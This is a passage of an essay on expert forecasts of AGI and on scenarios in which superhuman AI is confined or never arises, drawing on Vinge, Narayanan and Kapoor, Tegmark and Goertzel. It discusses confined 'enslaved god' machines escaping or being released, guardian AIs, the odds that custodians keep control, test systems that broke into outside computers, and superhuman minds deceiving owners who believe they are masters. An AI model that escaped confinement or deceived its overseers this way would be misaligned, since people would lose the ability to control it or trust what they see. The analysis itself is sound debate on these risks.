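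The remaining 20 per cent covers more than the chance that superhuman intelligence never arises. AGI might arrive in 2105. It might come sooner but cost ten times as much as human workers, or perform worse than them in a single occupation. A company might build it and not sell it. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The panellists might also disagree about whether a system qualified, or a ban or a war might prevent AGI that was technically feasible.

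The 80 per cent is also not the chance that superhuman intelligence will arise. A machine that slightly outperforms good professionals is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and one could exist for centuries without anything better replacing it.

The institute has itself confused predictions about the panel with predictions about the world. In an earlier survey, it asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert said 23 per cent. The institute first reported such figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves and corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because an expert can expect 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and still think they will be wrong.

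### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Sceptics still cite that figure, but AI has since gone from failing most of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them. This doesn't prove the AAAI's respondents wrong, because a system can solve research-level mathematics problems and still lack judgement in open-ended research. It is also unclear what would prove them wrong, because developers improved their models partly by adding more reinforcement learning, which could count either as scaling a current approach or as a new approach.

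A more recent poll found less scepticism. In the first nine days of October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough. The AAAI and Cybernews asked different people different questions, so we can't tell how many researchers changed their minds between the two polls.

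### How much depends on the wording

In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 per cent of respondents said that AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. On a generous reading, the best models of 2026 fit that definition. Another 24.3 per cent of respondents expected AGI within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years.

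The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can enter predictions, uses two definitions of general AI. In July 2026, its median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The second date is later partly because that system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car with a robot.

| Prediction | Main requirement | Central answer |
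|---|---|---|
| AGI, Cybernews | A well-trained person's level on a wide range of tasks | In 3 to 5 years |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Several tests of language, reasoning and learning | 2028 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | Harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
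| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2098 |

Stricter definitions generally have later forecast dates, but not always. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people, yet its date is eight years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Differences between the groups of respondents may explain this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Metaculus users may also be unusually interested in AI.

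### Questions about "never" and about control

A few surveys have allowed people to answer "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 170 people, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which the probability of such machines would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or ticked "never". Twenty-eight ticked "never" for 90 per cent, but someone who did so could still put the chance at 80 per cent. Only the two who ticked "never" for 10 per cent came close to ruling such machines out.

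Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 3.9 per cent of respondents (four people) thought AGI was unachievable and 2.9 per cent (three people) thought AI would never improve itself with little human help. With so few respondents, the true share of similar researchers who think AGI is unachievable could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. Few researchers seem to rule out human-level machines or self-improvement, but more may say "never" about superhuman intelligence.

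No major survey seems to have asked whether people could confine a superhuman machine and still use it. The closest was in 2023, when AI Impacts asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent. That doesn't imply a 90 per cent chance that control succeeds, because respondents might give a low figure if they expect that nobody will build such systems, or that losing control of them would do less damage.

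The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Other respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause the same outcome for any reason, including loss of control, and their median was 5 per cent, lower than the median for loss of control alone. AI Impacts treats these answers as similar in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The difference is small compared with the gap of decades between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

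There is more survey data on slowing AI down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents chose which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose faster progress, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower progress. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, according to Alliancy. These figures measure preferences, and a researcher who wants a halt may still think there is no chance of one.

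### How past forecasts have fared

Experts have often expected human-level AI too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes more recent predictions. Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Three months after that date, the best AI still scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Dario Amodei's forecast of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 has about a year left.

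Forecasts of particular AI abilities have more often been too cautious. Researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute wrote that results published soon afterwards suggested these predictions were substantially too low.

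The panel's predictions about METR's time horizons also quickly became outdated. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had given an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos Preview's horizon.

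Forecasts of AI test scores have not always been too low. Before 2025, the organisation AI Digest surveyed people on how AI would progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey was meant to track a view in which automated research leads to a surge in AI abilities. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

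Simon and Good overestimated progress, and their predictions were of the broader kind that matters here, so the recent underestimates are not enough reason to make every predicted date earlier. A forecaster can estimate next year's test scores by extending a trend and learn within months whether the method works, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting an intelligence explosion.

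## Scenarios of a world where superhuman intelligence is confined or absent

Writers of scenarios have to explain what happens instead of superhuman intelligence, which brings out assumptions that people can leave unstated when they answer "never" in a survey. Even a coherent scenario can be unlikely. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, admitted that a few scenarios can't cover every surprise. He recommended them because people who have imagined several futures can watch for the symptoms of each, and are more flexible than people who have counted on only one.

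### Machines that never wake up

Vinge had already looked for such symptoms in his 1993 essay. He described a 1992 workshop where researchers disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, engineers would close the smaller gap in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50.

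Hardware might not keep improving for 50 years, though. Vinge thought further improvements would require design work that people could not do without automating it. If automating that work requires intelligent machines, and intelligent machines require better hardware, engineers can build neither. Vinge expected that performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have superb equipment for processing sound and images, but nothing would ever "wake up". A simpler way to design chips, or a way to get intelligence out of existing ones, would remove the obstacle. Performance did not level off when Vinge expected. Engineers automated much of chip layout and built processors from many copies of the same simple unit, a design that turned out to suit neural networks.

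Vinge thought people would probably see such a world as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. He compared it to the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent forecast in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent argued that progress undermines itself because it depends on people with a strong drive to master their surroundings, and this drive weakens in people who grow up in security. He also thought the arts and sciences were running out of important new work to do. He expected people to settle into a comfortable, static world.

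Stent's world is stable because hardly anybody wants to change it. But progress may need only a few people who do. If one person in 10,000 stayed ambitious, a population of eight billion would include 800,000 such people. Even if comfort weakened people's ambition, it might not affect machines. Vinge noted that Stent explicitly said transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast. Stent's conclusion depends on the absence of superhuman intelligence, so his argument is no reason to think it won't arise.

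### The Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested that machines might stop improving because people can't write software that makes good use of better hardware. In the 1993 version, the obstacle was designing the hardware itself. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Vinge gave the example of air traffic control, where a human controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point. Customers lose interest in advanced chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow better chips. Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, is among the last things to stagnate. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

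These symptoms were mostly missing in 2026, when AI was writing much of the software at AI companies and the largest American technology firms were still increasing their spending on chips and buildings. That spending doesn't refute Vinge, since in his story people spend heavily before they give up. A lasting fall in demand for the best chips while engineers still knew how to improve them would be a better sign that he was right.

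Vinge then sketched three possibilities for the following tens of thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, great powers again threaten each other with enormous nuclear arsenals. Deterrence prevents war until it suddenly fails. Vinge doubted some of the direst claims about nuclear winter, but he knew of no other threat in which people put so much talent into destroying themselves.

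"The Golden Age" resembles Stent's future, except that people have thousands of years to work through the ideas that earlier generations were too hurried to notice. The population falls peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. Vinge hoped that people would also learn to stay young for centuries, because somebody who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to plan that far ahead. He thought it reasonable that the species would eventually become something greater, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years, so his most hopeful world without a singularity may only postpone superhuman intelligence.

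Vinge feared that a third scenario, "The Wheel of Time", was much more plausible. Natural disasters and wars repeatedly bring civilisation down, and survivors rebuild it, until a disaster kills everyone or does irreparable damage. Each recovery gives people another chance to solve the software problem. If their chance of success is one in ten per cycle, it is 65 per cent over ten cycles. Superhuman intelligence stays absent for good only if the problem is impossible to solve.

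Vinge's main remedy was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would survive a disaster on Earth and could learn from one another. He wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold first. Such settlements make sense if nobody can build superhuman intelligence, but they would be a problem for a civilisation that could build it and had banned it, because a settlement ten light years away might break the ban and nobody on Earth would know for ten years.

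Vinge did not expect any of this. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

### Capable machines without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that people can stay in control anyway. A "normal" technology can still be important. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they place AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet.

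Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their ancestors before technology, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They think AI will rarely do much better than people who use it, except where speed is decisive, as in chess. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh illustrates why the distinction between intelligence and power matters. After he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, somebody asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world.

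Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of superhuman AI into two steps: greater capability gives machines more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume the first step can't be stopped, so they try to give the machine good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop machines from gaining the power. They propose audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose to a less careful competitor.

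This world is stable mainly because people take a long time to make use of new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Where mistakes are dangerous, people have further reasons to go slowly. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tool look accurate in tests but was no help to a doctor who had not yet noticed the infection.

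In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They stressed that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough was evidence about their thesis. They doubted that AI that improved its own design would become superintelligent, since the main limits on its power lie outside it. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

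That concession matters more now that Anthropic says its model leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Events in 2026 also cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, because the systems that broke into outside computers were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the testers had failed to apply the access restrictions they recommend. That seems fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

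They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI outdid professional canvassers at raising donations comes close to refuting this, but they had already objected to similar tests because people often give to charity willingly. To settle the question, somebody would have to measure whether AI can persuade people to do things they will regret, which is hard to do ethically.

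Other critics accept the slow timetable but reject the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's effects could be gradual and still be unlike those of any past technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* applies the objection to jobs. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it's unclear where they would go if machines replaced those too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what AI should do and supervise it. That keeps people in charge only while they supervise well enough for their judgment to be worth following.

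Competition is the most likely thing to end the future described in "AI as Normal Technology". The paper points out that regulators stopped companies from cutting corners on safety in mining, meatpacking and aviation. But no regulator has authority over the great powers, and the paper explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis.

### Captives, guardians and machines that leave people alone

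The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0*. The institute summarizes them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). Several involve a confined superintelligence or none at all.

In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth. Its controllers hold the power and can use it for good or ill. The scenario involves a single captive mind, as in Vinge's objection, whereas Drexler envisions a world of AI services, which he describes in AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* as a pool of resources. The scenario lasts as long as the AI stays confined and nobody else builds an unconfined rival. The AI could escape, or a custodian could decide to release it.

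In another scenario, a superintelligent AI called the "gatekeeper" has the goal of preventing a second superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People live among robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and technological progress is blocked forever. This is probably the most stable of Tegmark's arrangements, since nobody could outwit the gatekeeper, but a mistake in its goal would be just as permanent. "As little as necessary" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much risk of a rival the gatekeeper should accept. To cut that risk from one in a million to one in a billion, it might have to watch every laboratory on Earth.

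In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian called an "AI nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would block dangerous technologies and help to end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel wanted to delay the strongest kind of superhuman intelligence to gain time to understand the singularity.

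In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. East Germany's secret police employed about one person for every 180 inhabitants, and at that rate a world state would need about 46 million employees. AI could do most of the surveillance instead, but the state would then have a strong reason to keep improving its AI and might break its own ban.

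In "reversion", everybody returns to a life like that of the Amish, the religious communities in North America that restrict modern technology. The comparison makes reversion look safer than it would be, because the Amish still have the protection of their country's army, hospitals and courts. Reversion would last only if no group anywhere rebuilt an industrial society, since that group could easily overpower the others. Innovation Vista mentions a gentler possibility from the book, an egalitarian society in which nobody has an incentive to build superintelligence. Like Stent's golden age, such a society could be ended by a few people who had the motive that everyone else lacked.

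Michael Nielsen suggested in 1998 that people might not need to confine superhuman machines. He defined a dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area that people care about controlling, and thought it far from certain that a very intelligent machine would want to do this. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria arguably both dominate the Earth, because they mostly need different things from it. A "limited AI" might likewise occupy a niche that people don't, and people might even benefit from it, as they do from the mould that makes penicillin.

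The comparison with bacteria is only partly reassuring, since people kill bacteria by the billion whenever they get in the way. People and computers also both need land and electricity. Nielsen's idea is more plausible in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would gain little by fighting over our share. But the machine would probably start on Earth, and would have to leave before its needs conflicted with ours. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted Vinge's talk, he thought wise machines would keep people as a backup, because people can function without large networks. Asked how long machines would be able to exterminate us before they became that wise, he said about four hours.

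| Scenario | Assumption | Who holds power | What keeps it stable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware levels off, with Stent's golden age | People can't automate the hardest design work | People, much as now | Weak machines can't improve themselves, and few people want change | Stagnation |
| A Return to MADness | Software fails and great powers rearm | Nuclear states | Deterrence | Nuclear war |
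| Vinge's Golden Age | Software fails and people grow wiser | People in general | Long lives and patient planning | A natural disaster |
| The Wheel of Time | Software fails and disasters recur | Whoever survives | Recovery after each collapse | A disaster without survivors |
| AI as normal technology | Machines gain power only as people grant it | People and organisations using AI | Slow adoption and many kinds of control | A race to give machines more power |
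| Enslaved god | Confinement works | The machine's controllers | Secure confinement and no rivals | Misuse or escape |
| Gatekeeper | A guardian AI keeps the right goal | The guardian | Its superior intelligence | A permanent mistake |
| AI nanny | A guardian keeps its goals for up to 200 years | The guardian, within limits | Its built-in inhibitions | A bad handover |
| Surveillance state | Officials can detect forbidden research | The state | Monitoring and punishment | Tyranny |
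| Reversion | Everyone gives up modern technology | Local communities | Custom and lost skills | Disease, famine or conquest |
| Limited AI | Machines want what people don't need | People and machines, in different fields | Little competition | A change in the machines' needs |

### Can custodians and guardians last?

Permanent confinement requires every future custodian to succeed. Suppose each generation of custodians serves for 25 years and has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the machine confined. The chance that it stays confined for a thousand years, or forty generations, is then 67 per cent. If ten countries each had such a machine, the chance that none escaped in that time would be less than 2 per cent. Few institutions have lasted a thousand years. Tegmark cites the Catholic Church, which has survived for two millennia and which critics accuse both of changing its goals too much and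 of changing them too little.

The calculation assumes that custodians never learn. If each generation halved the risk it inherited, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for ever. Custodians could also switch the machine off, but they would have to give up the wealth it produced and trust everyone else to do the same. Whether the risk falls or rises probably depends on whether they keep the machine as it is, because repeated upgrades would give each generation a new problem.

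A guardian would remove the need for reliable human custodians, but it is itself a superhuman intelligence, so its builders must solve the problem of control before it can help them. Goertzel's best reply is that his nanny needs to be only a little more intelligent than people, and that a few prohibitions are easier to specify than everything people value. But the prohibitions may be harder to specify than they look, because a guardian has to recognise superhuman AI to block it, and philosophers can't agree on what the term covers. If people knew how to build a trustworthy guardian, they could presumably build other trustworthy machines too, and would want the guardian mainly as protection against less careful builders.

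People may need permanent surveillance to prevent superhuman intelligence permanently, and that surveillance could do more harm than the technology. Supporters of a treaty can answer that inspectors need to watch chips and large data centres, not private lives. But if somebody could eventually train a superhuman machine at home, inspectors would have to either watch homes or give up on prevention.

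A confined mind may also have interests. If an enslaved god can suffer, its owners are doing it a serious wrong, perhaps on an enormous scale if they run many copies. Tegmark discusses building only machines without consciousness, which he calls the "zombie solution". This would avoid the cruelty, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and he worries that such a machine might escape and replace us, leaving a universe with a great deal of intelligence and nobody to experience anything. Another option is to give the machine a desire to serve, so that it has no wish to escape. People might still object to creating a willing slave, as they would to breeding human beings for the purpose.

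The owners might also be wrong about who is in charge. In the best future Vinge could imagine for people who chose to remain as they were, the superhuman minds might treat them kindly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Tegmark's "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In either world, the owners would see a helpful machine, unbroken locks and a long record of success, just as they would if the confinement worked.
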